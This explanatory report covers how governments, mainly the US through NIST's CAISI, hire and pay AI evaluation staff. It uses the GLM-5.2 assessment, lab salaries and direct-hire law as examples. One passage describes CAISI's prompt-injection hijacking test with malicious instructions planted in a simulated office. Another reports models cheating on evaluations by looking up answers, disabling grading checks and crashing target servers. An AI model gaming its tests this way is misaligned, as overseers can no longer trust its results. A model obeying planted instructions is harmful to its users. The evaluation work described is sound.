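# Hiring and keeping technical AI evaluation staff in government

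## What the work requires and how governments normally hire for it

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it behaves and how well its safeguards hold. Companies run these tests on their own models, and since 2023 several governments have built teams to run them independently. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does this work. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency of the Department of Commerce. The center opened as the US AI Safety Institute and was renamed CAISI in 2025 and CAISSI in 2026, though CAISI is the better-known name. The United Kingdom has the AI Security Institute (AISI). In the European Union, the AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models.

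All of these bodies need technical staff, meaning the researchers and engineers who design, run and write up evaluations, not lawyers, policy officials or managers. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, want to hire the same people. Government recruitment rules are much older than this competition and poorly suited to it, partly because of what the work requires of a single person.

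### One evaluation, from question to release

On June 16, 2026, the Beijing company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. CAISI's 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated July 8, compares the model's capabilities with those of the best American and Chinese models. It also examines how easily an attacker could turn the model against its user and what the model refuses to do. The staff had about three weeks to do this work.

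CAISI's evaluators first had to choose the tasks. Public benchmarks are cheap and outsiders can check them, but the answers may have been in a model's training data, and many older benchmarks no longer separate good models from better ones. On one public set of advanced school mathematics, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6%, between Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 (97.1%) and Claude Mythos Preview (99.5%). Judged on that test alone, it would have seemed equal to the American models. On PortBench, a private test that CAISI built, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, against 60.7% for Opus 4.8 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview. In PortBench, a model receives a working command-line tool written in one programming language and rebuilds it in another, and hidden test cases check the result. Z.ai had placed its model's coding ability roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but on PortBench CAISI measured it well below the older Opus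 4.6.

The hijacking test took more work to build. CAISI's staff created a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents, planted malicious instructions in them, and checked whether a model working as an assistant would carry the instructions out. For each combination of model, attacker task and route of attack, they used one set of scenarios to pick the strongest of 31 publicly known attacks and another set to measure its success. Using the same scenarios for both would have inflated the result.

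CAISI also rewrote one of the cyber benchmarks, ExploitBench, to run in Inspect, AISI's software framework for evaluations. ExploitBench comes from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and uses 41 recent vulnerabilities in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The staff downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on their own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. They chose a compressed version because Z.ai seems to serve that version to users, and they reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure that neither the compression nor a configuration mistake was lowering the results.

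A low score can mean that the model is weak or that the tester prompted it badly, so evaluators spend much of their effort on getting a model's best performance, which is called elicitation. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a custom prompt from Z.ai that fixes the format of the answer. Without it, scores were 5–10% lower. A mistake like this produces no error message, so the run finishes normally but gives the wrong score. CAISI tested the capabilities of the American models with system-level safeguards switched off, because a refusal would otherwise have counted as an inability.

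Test results also depend on how long the model is allowed to work. For AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, British staff built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which they estimate would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. Its performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens (word fragments that the model reads or writes), so the result is better read as a lower bound on its ability.

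Analysis begins with reading what the models did. Hamin and Edelman, writing for CAISI in late 2025, described a search through old test logs for cheating. They found models looking up solutions online, disabling the checks meant to grade them, and crashing a target server instead of exploiting the flaw specified in the task. In at least 4.8% of the logs from one internal cyber benchmark, the model succeeded by crashing the server. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes evaluators searching through hundreds of pages of model reasoning for much the same purpose. In AISI's cyber testing, Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, which targets industrial control systems. It got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI declined to conclude that the model is bad at attacking industrial systems, although the score alone would have suggested that.

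To put models on one scale, CAISI borrowed a method from exam design called item response theory. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, each task j has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

The odds of success are then e raised to the power θᵢ − δⱼ, so adding about 2.3 to a model's ability multiplies its odds by ten on every task. CAISI shows that increase as 400 points on its scale. When CAISI fitted the method to 15 benchmarks and 35 models, GLM-5.2 scored near GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Using one number per model is a strong simplification, which CAISI defends by citing the method's simplicity and predictive performance. CAISI also fitted the cyber tasks separately, and GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, on those tasks.

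The work therefore calls for engineering skill and research judgement in the same person. The model version, the prompt and the point at which a run stops are all set in code, and each affects what the final score means. An engineer who doesn't understand those effects will produce results that look clean but are wrong, and a researcher who can't read the code won't notice the error. A larger team can divide the labour to some extent, and IFP's staffing estimate assumes that it can do so over time, with engineers building tests early on and staff then moving to running them for many years before major updates are needed. AISI's experience gives some reason to doubt that tests will last that long. Its cyber tests went from chat questions to single puzzles to whole simulated networks in about three years, and AISI already expects networks without defenders to become too easy. If tests become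 outdated that quickly, the team will always need people to build new ones.

CAISI's GLM-5.2 assessment, released on July 17, names no authors and describes no internal review, but it quotes Z.ai's stock-market value as of that day, so someone was evidently still editing it then. Some review is public. In January 2026, CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced draft guidance that divides the job into choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. It invited comments for 60 days. One response, Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), draws on the researchers' own work on the reliability of AI agents.

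Publication matters a lot here because outsiders can't rerun private tests. DeepSeek's own figures showed another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about level with American models that were two months old, while CAISI (2026) estimated that it was about eight months behind the frontier. An American agency has an obvious interest in finding that Chinese models trail American ones. CAISI responds to that suspicion by saying that it committed to its benchmarks in advance and published its settings, budgets and statistical model, which sceptics can examine and dispute.

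Publication also matters to the people who do the work, because researchers use signed papers to show employers what they have done. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication on the statistics of benchmark testing, lists six authors, any of whom can show it to a future employer. The GLM-5.2 assessment is unsigned, so it is less useful to whoever wrote it as evidence of their work.

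### Competitive hiring and graded pay

Governments usually hire civil servants through competitive hiring. The agency advertises the post openly, assesses every applicant against criteria set beforehand, and appoints on merit. In the United States, personnel specialists check applications against minimum qualifications and rate those that pass, veterans receive a preference, and the hiring manager chooses from the resulting list. British law also requires selection on merit after fair and open competition, and the EU institutions have traditionally recruited permanent officials through open competitions.

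These hiring rules are meant to prevent patronage. In nineteenth-century Washington, the winning party gave government jobs to its supporters. A disappointed office-seeker shot President Garfield in 1881, and two years later Congress passed the Pendleton Act, the foundation of the American merit system. In Britain, the Northcote–Trevelyan report had recommended competitive examinations in 1854. Open advertisements give people without connections a chance, and written criteria give rejected applicants grounds for complaint. Both practices also make it harder for a minister to staff a laboratory with friends. An evaluation body needs that protection more than most agencies because its findings have to convince foreign governments, companies and the opposition party.

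Hiring this way takes longer and makes it somewhat harder to tell applicants apart on the skills that matter most. A personnel specialist can verify a degree and years of experience, but it is much harder to tell from a form whether an applicant would have noticed the missing mathematics prompt.

Graded pay has a similar justification. The main American schedule has fifteen grades with ten steps in each, plus a supplement for expensive cities. A post's duties determine its grade, and the holder moves up the steps mostly through length of service. So two people who do the same job earn roughly the same, a manager can't reward favourites, and the legislature can predict the wage bill. NIST has long used broader pay bands instead of the fifteen grades. The top step of the highest grade, GS-15, paid $195,200 in Washington in 2025. IFP reckons that CAISI's scientists and engineers need pay at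 or above the GS-15 level, and that senior researchers and team leaders need more than its top step.

The best general measure of how such a pay scale affects educated staff is the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) report *Comparing the Compensation of Federal and Private-Sector Employees in 2022* (2024). It uses a large household survey to compare the hourly wages of full-time federal civilians with those of private-sector workers of similar education, occupation, experience, location, size of employer and demographic characteristics. It then adds the cost of benefits such as pensions, health insurance and paid leave.

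| Highest education | Federal wages against private | Benefits | Total compensation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school or less | +17% | +88% | +40% |
| Bachelor's degree | −10% | +44% | +5% |
| Master's degree | −17% | +28% | −4% |
| Professional degree or doctorate | −29% | +1% | −22% |

Federal workers in the most educated group, those with doctorates or professional degrees, earn an average of $62.30 an hour in wages, compared with $87.40 in the private sector. The gap is wider among the highest earners because federal wages vary less. At the 90th percentile of this group, a federal worker earns far less than a private-sector worker. The government compares best on pensions, but these reward long service and are worth little to someone who plans to spend two or three years in government.

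The comparison is an imperfect guide to pay for AI evaluators, and most of its gaps lead it to understate the true difference. The doctorate row combines AI researchers with lawyers and doctors. CBO left out stock options and could not adjust for ability or motivation. The federal sample was small, at 1,155 people, of whom only roughly a tenth would fall in the most educated group. The adjustment for employer size has the opposite effect. CBO matched federal workers with people at large firms, which pay more, and without that adjustment the overall wage gap would have been 4% instead of 10%. This matters little here, because the rival employers are large firms that pay far above the average.

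### What the frontier labs offer

The labs advertise recognisably the same job. Anthropic's *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (RSP Evaluations)*, a 2025 posting, sought people to build automated tests of whether the company's models are safe to release. In January 2026, OpenAI's *Researcher, Preparedness* (2026) offered a base salary of $310,000 to $460,000, plus equity and, for eligible employees, a bonus. In February, OpenAI's *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks* (2026) offered $295,000 to $445,000. By June the range for the same job title was $380,000 to $500,000, a rise of 29% at the bottom in about four months. OpenAI advertised that higher range again in September for a researcher on agent safety training and evaluations. The increase did not apply to every post, as OpenAI still listed one on risk mitigations at the lower range in August.

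Some outlying jobs pay more. Shibu (2025), in *OpenAI Is Prepared to Pay Someone $555,000*, reported that OpenAI was offering a base salary of $555,000, plus equity, for the head of its team that tests new models for dangerous capabilities. A copy of Anthropic's 2026 job post *Research Engineer, Frontier Red Team (Autonomy)* on the job board Jobera lists pay between $320,000 and $850,000 and visa sponsorship, though the copy is weaker evidence than the company's own page.

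Even the lowest of these figures, $295,000, is about 50% more than the 2025 ceiling of the American scale. It is also far above CBO's private-sector benchmark of $87.40 an hour, or roughly $182,000 over a full working year. The 29% gap that CBO measured therefore compares federal pay with pay in ordinary well-paid private jobs, and the gap with the labs is considerably larger. AISI pays its technical staff an allowance on top of the civil service scale for this reason. Equity is hard to compare with a salary because its value depends on the company's later share price, but the federal pay scale includes nothing like it.

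Computing power is also part of what an employer can offer. A researcher at a lab works with the clusters that train the models and can study a model long before the public sees it. For its GLM-5.2 comparison, CAISI accessed the OpenAI and Anthropic models through cloud services. IFP estimated that a fully equipped CAISI would cost $84 million a year. It set computing at 8% of staff and overhead costs, or somewhat under $6 million by its formula. CAISI's total budget at the time was about $15 million.

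The labs can also hire faster, because the law doesn't require a private company to advertise a post, rate every applicant or draw up a ranked list, as an agency must. If two interviewers like a candidate, the company can make an offer the next day. An applicant who is waiting for an agency to finish its rating may well already have an offer from a lab.

### Shortage, and the price of being allowed to publish

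Officials often attribute unfilled technical posts to a shortage of AI talent. Economists use "shortage" more narrowly, to mean that employers want more workers than will accept the wage on offer. If an agency has ten posts at $195,000 and only four suitable people accept, it is six short. At $350,000 it might fill all ten, which would end its shortage without any increase in the total number of evaluators.

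Left alone, employers who run short bid the wage up until enough people train for the work or move into it. OpenAI's repricing of its cybersecurity post looks like an instance. An agency on a graded scale can't respond in that way, because it would have to raise pay for everyone in the grade, including those in occupations where it already has plenty of applicants. CBO's table has the shape one would expect from this: the same government pays some workers well above the market and others well below it. (US law has its own test for a "severe shortage of candidates", which decides when an agency may skip the ranking of applicants.)

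It is uncertain how much raising pay would help. People with both of the skills an evaluator needs take years to train, so in the short run a government that raises its wage is mostly competing with the labs for the same people, and the labs can raise their wages too. Faster hiring keeps candidates who would accept the government's wage but lose patience with the process, though it does not attract those who decline because of the wage.

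Workers also accept lower pay in exchange for things they value, and scientists are known to value the freedom to publish. The difficulty lies in measuring how much. The best researchers tend to receive both higher salaries and more freedom, so a plain comparison across people can make it look as if freedom costs nothing. The economist Scott Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, got round this by collecting several job offers made to the same person. His subjects were postdoctoral biologists. In outline, the regression is

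wage offered to person i by employer j = aᵢ + b × (publishing allowed at j) + other features of the job + error.

The term aᵢ (a "fixed effect") captures whatever makes person i valuable to every employer, so b depends only on differences among offers to the same person. If a biologist could earn $80,000 at a firm that keeps research secret and $60,000 at one that lets her publish, the difference is the salary she would give up to publish. The salaries are invented, but the 25% discount is the average Stern reported in the 1999 working paper. The abstract of the 2004 version gives the direction of the effect but not the number. The result held when he left out academic jobs, but it depended critically on the fixed effects.

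Firms may have their own reasons to let staff publish. Stern distinguishes researchers' taste for science from the possibility that open research gives a firm access to discoveries made elsewhere. A firm that profits from publishing could afford to pay its scientists more for it, which would reduce the discount, so their taste for science may be stronger than the 25% discount would indicate.

Stern's 25% discount is at best a rough guide to the AI market, because it comes from early-career biologists who were choosing between employers more than twenty years ago, in a far less overheated field. Even a discount that size would not close the gap. A quarter off OpenAI's $380,000 leaves $285,000, about $90,000 above the 2025 GS-15 ceiling, and a quarter off $295,000 leaves about $221,000, which is also above it. To accept the ceiling, a candidate at the bottom of those two ranges would have to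 take 49% or 34% less pay, before counting any equity. Some people will, for the sake of public service or to test every company's models instead of one company's. But Stern's biologists took less pay for the freedom to publish more than a rival employer would allow, and AI labs publish research too. An agency that stops publishing, as CAISI did at one point, no longer offers that freedom.

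## How direct hire works: a vacancy at the US AI testing centre

On February 3, 2026, NIST advertised a post on CAISI's Frontier Assessment team, whose staff evaluate American and foreign AI systems, track AI progress and brief officials. The notice, NIST's *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), stayed open until February 23. A copy on the job board FreshGovJobs lists a salary of $121,785 to $197,200. NIST recruited under direct-hire authority, which lets it appoint any qualified applicant without rating, ranking or veterans' preference. It justified this by citing "a severe shortage of candidates" in the occupation. Because that phrase is a legal term, it is weaker evidence about the market for AI evaluators than it may seem.

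### The shortage test

Direct-hire authority comes from section 3304 of title 5, *Competitive service; examinations*, in the U.S. Code. An agency may use it if the agency has given public notice of the post and the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring and pay rules for most federal agencies, has found either a severe shortage of candidates or a critical hiring need. OPM can delegate that finding. Older documents cite the clause as 3304(a)(3), but Congress moved it to (b)(3) in December 2024. Under *Coverage and purpose* in the Code of Federal Regulations, the post must be in the competitive service and no higher than GS-15 or its equivalent, and an agency's request must come from its chief human capital officer.

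A critical hiring need arises from outside pressure, such as an emergency, a threat, a new law or a presidential initiative, according to *Direct-Hire Authority* in the Code of Federal Regulations. Under *Definitions* in the same code, an agency has a severe shortage of candidates only if it is having trouble finding people with the right skills even after extensive recruitment, extended announcement periods and, where they apply, incentives or special salary rates.

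There are eight kinds of evidence for a shortage in *Severe shortage of candidates* in the Code of Federal Regulations:

- workforce planning
- employment trends
- national or regional skills shortages
- what the agency has already tried
- the availability and quality of candidates
- how attractive the location is
- how attractive the duties are
- anything else relevant, such as special requirements of the post or the pay flexibilities that the agency has used

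An agency doesn't need all eight, but it should address each one that applies and attach documents, generally from the past year, according to OPM's *Direct Hire Authority*. Examples include counts of applications, well-qualified candidates, offers and refusals.

The regulation comes close to addressing whether higher pay would end the shortage only where it mentions special salary rates and other pay flexibilities. An agency can therefore support its case for direct hire by showing that good candidates keep turning down its salary, even though direct hire only lets it offer the same salary sooner.

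Direct hire sets aside sections 3309 to 3318 of title 5 and the related regulations. This removes competitive rating and ranking, veterans' preference, and the old "rule of three", which limited managers to the three highest-ranked candidates. The agency must still advertise the job on USAJOBS, the government's job site, and give priority to qualified federal employees who have lost their positions. The person selected must meet the minimum qualifications and the rules on citizenship, suitability and the employment of relatives.

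### Which authority NIST used

NIST could have issued this notice under at least three legal authorities. One is OPM's government-wide direct-hire authority for AI posts, which covers IT specialists, but OPM based it on a critical hiring need, whereas NIST cited a shortage. Another is a 2019 rule that lets the head of a department declare a severe shortage of IT specialists without asking OPM first. Appointments under that rule last from one to four years, which would suit the Frontier Assessment post fairly well.

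The remaining possibility, NIST's own authority, is the most likely because of another CAISI vacancy. NIST advertised for a social scientist on the Partnerships team to manage relations with frontier labs, and it used the same sentence about a severe shortage. A social scientist isn't an IT specialist, and social science is on none of OPM's government-wide lists. NIST's own authority covers both posts. This is an inference, since neither notice cites a legal code. The personnel form for the eventual appointment would show which authority was used, because OPM has agencies enter BYO for an authority of their own and BAJ for the government-wide AI grant.

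NIST has had special personnel rules since 1987, when OPM approved a trial of a different pay and hiring system there. OPM also agreed then that every occupation in NIST's scientific and engineering career path, from pay band III up, was a shortage category. According to *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2012) in the Federal Register, NIST piloted direct hire under section 3304 from January 2011. It then gave the Department of Commerce a statistical analysis of direct hire's effect on veterans and a justification for the shortage finding. After consulting OPM, the department approved permanent use in April 2012 but excluded three occupations, including IT management.

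NIST added all three in April 2019. In its Federal Register notice, *Alternative Personnel Management System (APMS)* (2019), it cited its hiring needs and the president's management agenda but published no shortage figures. So when NIST declares a severe shortage in an AI vacancy, it is applying a standing category that dates back to 1987 and covers nearly all its scientists and engineers above the junior bands. There may well be a severe shortage of AI evaluators, but NIST didn't have to demonstrate one to publish this vacancy notice.

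### One applicant, two routes

Suppose an applicant finished a doctorate in machine learning two years ago and has since built evaluation software at a university. Suppose also that 200 people apply and 60 of them meet the minimum qualifications. (These numbers are invented.)

The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) describes the competitive route, which starts with a job analysis in which the agency identifies the job's tasks and the skills they need. After the job notice closes, personnel staff check whether each applicant is legally eligible and then whether they are qualified. Until 2025, many agencies ranked applicants by questionnaires in which they scored themselves. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) has ended this practice, and agencies must now include at least one technical or alternative assessment,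 such as a work sample or structured interview. Under the "rule of many", which OPM made final in September 2025, the agency sets a cut-off score and sends the manager the names above it, and the evaluation team considers only those applicants.

With direct hire, NIST refers everyone who meets the minimum qualifications to the selecting official. All 60 names go forward, unranked.

| Stage | Competitive hiring | Direct hire | Time saved |
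|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of the vacancy | Agency hiring committee decides | Same | None |
| Public notice | USAJOBS | Same | None |
| First check | Staff check eligibility and minimum qualifications | Same | None |
| Assessment | Staff or experts test the qualified applicants | No scored test in NIST's notice | Most of the saving |
| Ranking | Staff rank by score, allow for veterans' preference and draw up a list | All qualified applicants go forward | Some |
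| Interviews and choice | Manager chooses from 12 | Manager chooses from 60 | None, and possibly a loss |
| Offer and vetting | Checks follow the offer | Same | None |

If testing and ranking would have taken four weeks, skipping them means the applicant hears from the team four weeks sooner. OPM's standard workflow takes 80 days (USA Staffing, *Time to Hire Overview*, 2023), so this would shorten it by about a third. Government Executive (2021) reported an actual average of 106 days in fiscal 2017, though that figure is old and covers every kind of federal job. Four weeks can matter to someone who already has an offer from a lab, but she still has to wait through the rest of the notice period, the first check and the vetting.

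The manager with 60 names also has to choose among them. FEDmanager's *MSPB Evaluates Use of Direct Hire Authority in Federal Agencies* reports that OPM's guidance suggests agencies avoid comparing candidates by taking qualified ones in the order they applied. The Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB), which studies and protects the federal merit system, found that some agencies assess and compare candidates anyway, which adds time. It suggested that these agencies want good people, not simply the first who qualify.

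CAISI would be right to do the same. The qualifications in the notice show that an applicant can meet the minimum standard without being able to do evaluation work, so it doesn't make sense to take the first qualified applicant. The technical team will therefore have to do much of the comparison that the personnel office no longer does. Its researchers are better judges of applicants, but reading applications takes them away from testing, and a small team has little time to spare.

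NIST reserves the right to make additional selections from the vacancy and to share applications with its other managers. It can therefore fill a second post from the same 60 people without a new 20-day announcement.

### What NIST asks of applicants

The post belongs to series 2210, the federal occupation for IT specialists. Every applicant must show IT-related experience in attention to detail, customer service, oral communication and problem solving. NIST defines customer service as working with people who use the team's services or products, resolving their problems and knowing what products and services are available. These requirements are a poor fit for someone who measures whether a model can write exploits. However, the definition includes colleagues and other agencies as customers, so a researcher who has maintained a shared testing tool or briefed officials could probably satisfy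 it. She would have to know to include that work in the first two pages of her résumé, because NIST reads only those pages.

In the two-page résumé, the applicant must give the month and year and the hours she worked for each job to get any credit for it. She must also show the specialised experience required for the level she wants. A typical academic CV, with a long list of papers and little about hours or customers, would be a bad way to apply. Even under direct hire, NIST's human resources office decides who is eligible before the selecting official sees any applicants, so a strong researcher can fail at this stage because of how she described her work.

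Her doctorate doesn't qualify her either, because NIST states that "Education cannot be used to qualify for this position". She may be able to count her doctoral research, since NIST credits unpaid as well as paid experience, but she would have to present it as work. NIST's notice for the social scientist vacancy includes the same sentence, even though it lists a degree as one way to meet the basic requirements. The sentence is probably standard text in NIST's notices, and applicants for that post have to work out which instruction applies.

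The specialised experience requirement is much closer to the job. At the lower of the two levels, NIST asks for a year of work that shows a technical understanding of machine learning or software engineering, experience in AI research or building software systems, and contributions to team projects. At the higher level, it asks for a year of more senior work, including advanced expertise, designing research methods or systems, and leading technical teams. Both levels accept either research or software experience, so an applicant can qualify with only one of the two skills an evaluation needs, and interviewers have to find out whether she has the other.

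NIST doesn't ask for publications for this vacancy, and the listed duties include briefings and communication with government officials but no published papers. Neither direct hire nor the IT series is the reason. NIST used the same series, four competencies, page limit and education rule to recruit a research scientist for CAISI's Applied Systems team, which studies AI in real-world use, but it required "a track record of authorship on high-quality, peer-reviewed research" and listed writing research publications among the duties. NIST's notice for the Agent Security team lists novel research among the duties.

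So CAISI can select for research writing within the existing rules, but it chose not to for Frontier Assessment. That choice is reasonable, because many good engineers have never published, some because their employers kept their work confidential, and a publication requirement would exclude them. The drawback is that the formal screening doesn't show whether a new hire can write up a result for sceptical outsiders. The notice also gives researchers who want to publish little reason to expect that they could. Freedom to publish may help compensate scientists for lower pay, but NIST didn't mention it in the advertisement for this low-paid post.

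After selection, the new employee must pass a drug test and may have to serve a one-year trial. Her employment ends after that year unless she receives written certification that keeping her advances the public interest. NIST may consider its own needs and goals as well as her performance, so good work alone doesn't guarantee that she stays. The appointment is for a limited term, which NIST may extend up to four years without further competition. Someone leaving a permanent job at a lab would have to accept those risks on top of a pay cut.

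The application includes four optional, unscored narrative questions. Applicants must certify that they used their own words, without a consultant or a language model. OPM's 2025 hiring plan prescribes four essay questions for announcements at GS-5 and above. According to the Congressional Research Service, one is about how the applicant would advance the president's executive orders and policy priorities. If NIST uses these four questions, the one about the president's priorities is awkward for a testing body that needs to look impartial, even if nobody scores the answers.

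### Pay bands and the limits of direct hire

The two levels in the notice are ZP-IV and ZP-V. ZP is NIST's scientific and engineering career path, one of four in NIST's *Alternative Personnel Management System* (2026), each with five pay bands. Applicants need a year of experience at the level of GS-12 or above to qualify for ZP-IV, and a year at GS-14 or above for ZP-V. Band IV therefore corresponds roughly to GS-13 and GS-14, and band V to GS-15.

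Pay bands give managers more freedom over individual salaries than the ordinary scale does. NIST links raises to performance, and it can start a new hire at a higher salary or pay recruitment and retention allowances in selected cases. An OPM evaluation covering 1988 to 1995, which NIST cited in 2012, found that NIST had become more competitive for talent and had kept more of its top performers than a comparison group had. This is good evidence that the flexibility helped, but it comes from a period when no employer was offering evaluators $380,000 plus equity.

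NIST's pay bands still move with the federal scale, because its personnel plan tied changes in them to the general and local increases in federal pay (Federal Register, 1997). The top of the posted range, $197,200, is only about 1% above the 2025 ceiling for GS-15 in Washington, so it trails the labs' salaries by almost as much as that ceiling does. Strong performance can move an employee towards the top of her band more quickly, but paying her more than the band's maximum would require a different legal power, because direct hire covers only selection.

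Direct hire does not shorten vetting either. Background and security investigations, medical reviews and negotiation over a start date can all follow the offer, so OPM lets an agency complete an appointment after a direct-hire authority has expired, as long as the written offer went out in time. The new employee must also file a confidential financial disclosure within 30 days of starting. An applicant who heard from CAISI four weeks early could lose that time waiting for clearance.

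The agency also needs approval and money for the post. An executive order of October 2025 directs each agency to set up a committee that approves the creation or filling of every vacancy. Under federal law, an agency can employ only as many people as Congress funds. Ten evaluators at the top of NIST's posted range would cost almost $2 million a year before benefits. That is about 13% of the roughly $15 million that CAISI had to spend when the Institute for Progress estimated its needs.

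## Government-wide direct hire for AI posts in the United States since 2023

NIST has its own standing authority for direct hire, but most agencies have no comparable authority. To appoint AI staff without rating and ranking applicants, they usually rely on government-wide authorities that OPM grants for particular occupations. OPM created or widened three of these between September 2023 and September 2024, during a White House drive to recruit AI specialists into government. All three were still on OPM's list in August 2026. It is much harder to establish how many people agencies hired under them, how many of those people stayed through the staff cuts of 2025, and whether any of them evaluate AI systems.

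### The three grants

The two older grants date from October 2018, one for scientific and technical occupations and the other for cybersecurity. On OPM's 2020 list, the science grant included mathematicians and statisticians and was due to expire on October 10, 2023. In September 2023, OPM extended the grant and added data scientists and operations researchers, who use mathematical models to plan things such as supply and scheduling.

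OPM added the AI grant on December 29, 2023, declaring a critical hiring need and citing Executive Order 14110 on AI, which President Biden had signed two months earlier. The AI grant starts at GS-9, a level that people often enter with a master's degree, while the science and cyber grants start at GS-11 and GS-12. In September 2024 OPM extended the science and cyber grants to December 31, 2028, when the AI grant also ends.

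| Grant | Occupations most useful to an evaluation team | Grades | Notable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | Data scientists, statisticians, mathematicians, operations researchers | GS-11 to GS-15 | None specific to AI |
| Cybersecurity | Computer scientists, computer engineers, IT specialists | GS-12 to GS-15 | IT specialists must spend most of their time on cyber work |
| AI | IT specialists, computer scientists, computer engineers, management and program analysts | GS-9 to GS-15 | Program analysts must design and develop AI systems |

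OPM's condition for program analysts seems aimed at people who build AI systems. The analysts' work must involve designing and developing systems that use machine learning, and they need the technical skills on OPM's 2023 list of AI competencies. Someone who tests another organisation's model might struggle to meet that condition, although an agency could appoint her as a computer scientist instead. Together, the three grants of direct-hire authority cover most of a technical evaluation team, including data scientists who read logs, statisticians who fit scoring models and engineers who build simulated networks.

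OPM also supported temporary appointments under Schedule A to carry out the executive order. Schedule A belongs to the excepted service and covers posts for which a competitive examination would be impracticable. In an emergency, one of its clauses lets an agency hire anyone able to do the work for up to 60 days. OPM (2024) reported that agencies had made more use of temporary Schedule A appointments for AI. An agency can use direct hire to give a temporary appointee a permanent job, but it must first advertise the job and consider the other qualified applicants.

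As of August 24, 2026, OPM listed all three grants as running to the end of 2028 unless it ends them sooner. Agencies will therefore be able to use them in December 2026 if OPM has not ended them by then.

The direct-hire authority for AI posts remains in effect, although President Trump revoked the order behind it, Executive Order 14110, in January 2025. Many of the structures the order set up also survived, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government*. OPM still describes the authority as support for that order, which is legally awkward because the presidential initiative that justified the critical hiring need is gone. OPM evidently doesn't see this as a problem. In the memo *Human Resources Flexibilities for Recruiting and Retaining Information Technology, Cyber, Artificial Intelligence*, Hinton (2025) reminded agencies' personnel chiefs that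 direct hire for AI posts was available. It is less clear whether agencies can still make the Schedule A appointments, because those were meant to carry out the revoked order.

### What the 2023–24 hiring drive produced

Three White House offices convened the AI and Tech Talent Task Force, which ran the hiring drive. Its report, *Increasing AI Capacity Across the Federal Government* (2024), described progress to the president in April 2024. Agencies had hired more than 150 people by then. At least 15 agencies had hired an AI professional, according to CIO Dive. Government Executive (2024) put the total above 200 in July, and OPM put it above 250 in November.

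These counts are only roughly comparable because they use different labels, such as "AI and AI-enabling" roles and "AI practitioners". They suggest that hiring slowed from about 150 people in the first six months to about 100 in the next six or seven. In the spring, agencies were planning more than 500 additional hires by the end of fiscal 2025.

Applications for AI and related roles between January and March 2024 were double those in similar periods of the two previous years. The copy of the task force's report in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, also gives a 288% rise in applications, which is nearly a quadrupling, so the two figures must cover different jobs or use different baselines. OPM (2024) reported that more than 1,700 people registered for a federal job fair in April 2024. These figures don't show how many applicants could do the work, but a lack of applications doesn't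 explain the modest number of hires.

Denise Zheng of Accenture Federal Services, which sells technology services to the government, told Government Executive that the hiring numbers were impressive given the competition from technology companies. She has a point, because agencies had rarely advertised for AI skills before. According to TechRadar's *As the Federal Government races to adopt AI, talent, transparency, and flexibility*, fewer than 3% of the roughly 56,000 technical jobs the government has advertised since 2016 explicitly called for AI capabilities. That is under 1,700 advertisements in about a decade, so 250 hires in one year was a real increase.

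The drive is still poor evidence for direct hire, because none of the counts separates direct hires from Schedule A appointments or ordinary competitive ones. In September 2024 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that OPM had reviewed hiring flexibilities, considered excepted appointments, coordinated AI hiring and issued pay guidance, as the executive order required. That finding doesn't show what those steps achieved.

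The published counts also don't show how many of the 250 did evaluation or safety work. The order was meant to bring in people to help the government use AI, make policy and do research. The best-known team from the drive, the Department of Homeland Security's AI Corps, mostly helped the government use AI. It had its first ten experts by mid-2024. *DHS Launches AI Corps with First 10 Expert Hires* (Werner, 2024), a company blog post with later updates, reported that it grew to more than 30 technologists working on cybersecurity, immigration services and infrastructure protection. People who put AI into an immigration office need to test whether the tool suits that office, whereas CAISI tests what a model could do regardless of who uses it. The figure of 250 is therefore a poor measure of the government's capacity for CAISI's kind of testing.

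Michael Boyce, who directed the AI Corps, credited the hiring authorities with helping him find and keep staff. He said in GovCIO Media's *Federal AI Chiefs Laud Hiring Authorities in Search for AI Talent* that agencies should stop advertising AI jobs under the title "IT specialist", because many candidates don't know what it means and technology companies have no such job. His own department advertised for an "artificial intelligence technology expert". NIST advertised for a "Member of Technical Staff", a title AI labs also use, although applicants still had to meet the requirements for IT specialists.

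### Recent hires and the cuts of 2025

A direct hire normally serves a one-year probationary period, unless earlier federal service counts towards it. Probation is legally the last stage of hiring, and until it ends the employee has few of the protections of other civil servants. GAO's *Federal Workforce* (2026) explains that, before 2025, an agency deciding whether to retain a probationary employee had to consider whether the employee's performance or conduct was unsatisfactory. That standard already made it easier to dismiss a probationary employee than a permanent one. An agency ordered to cut staff quickly could therefore start with its newest employees.

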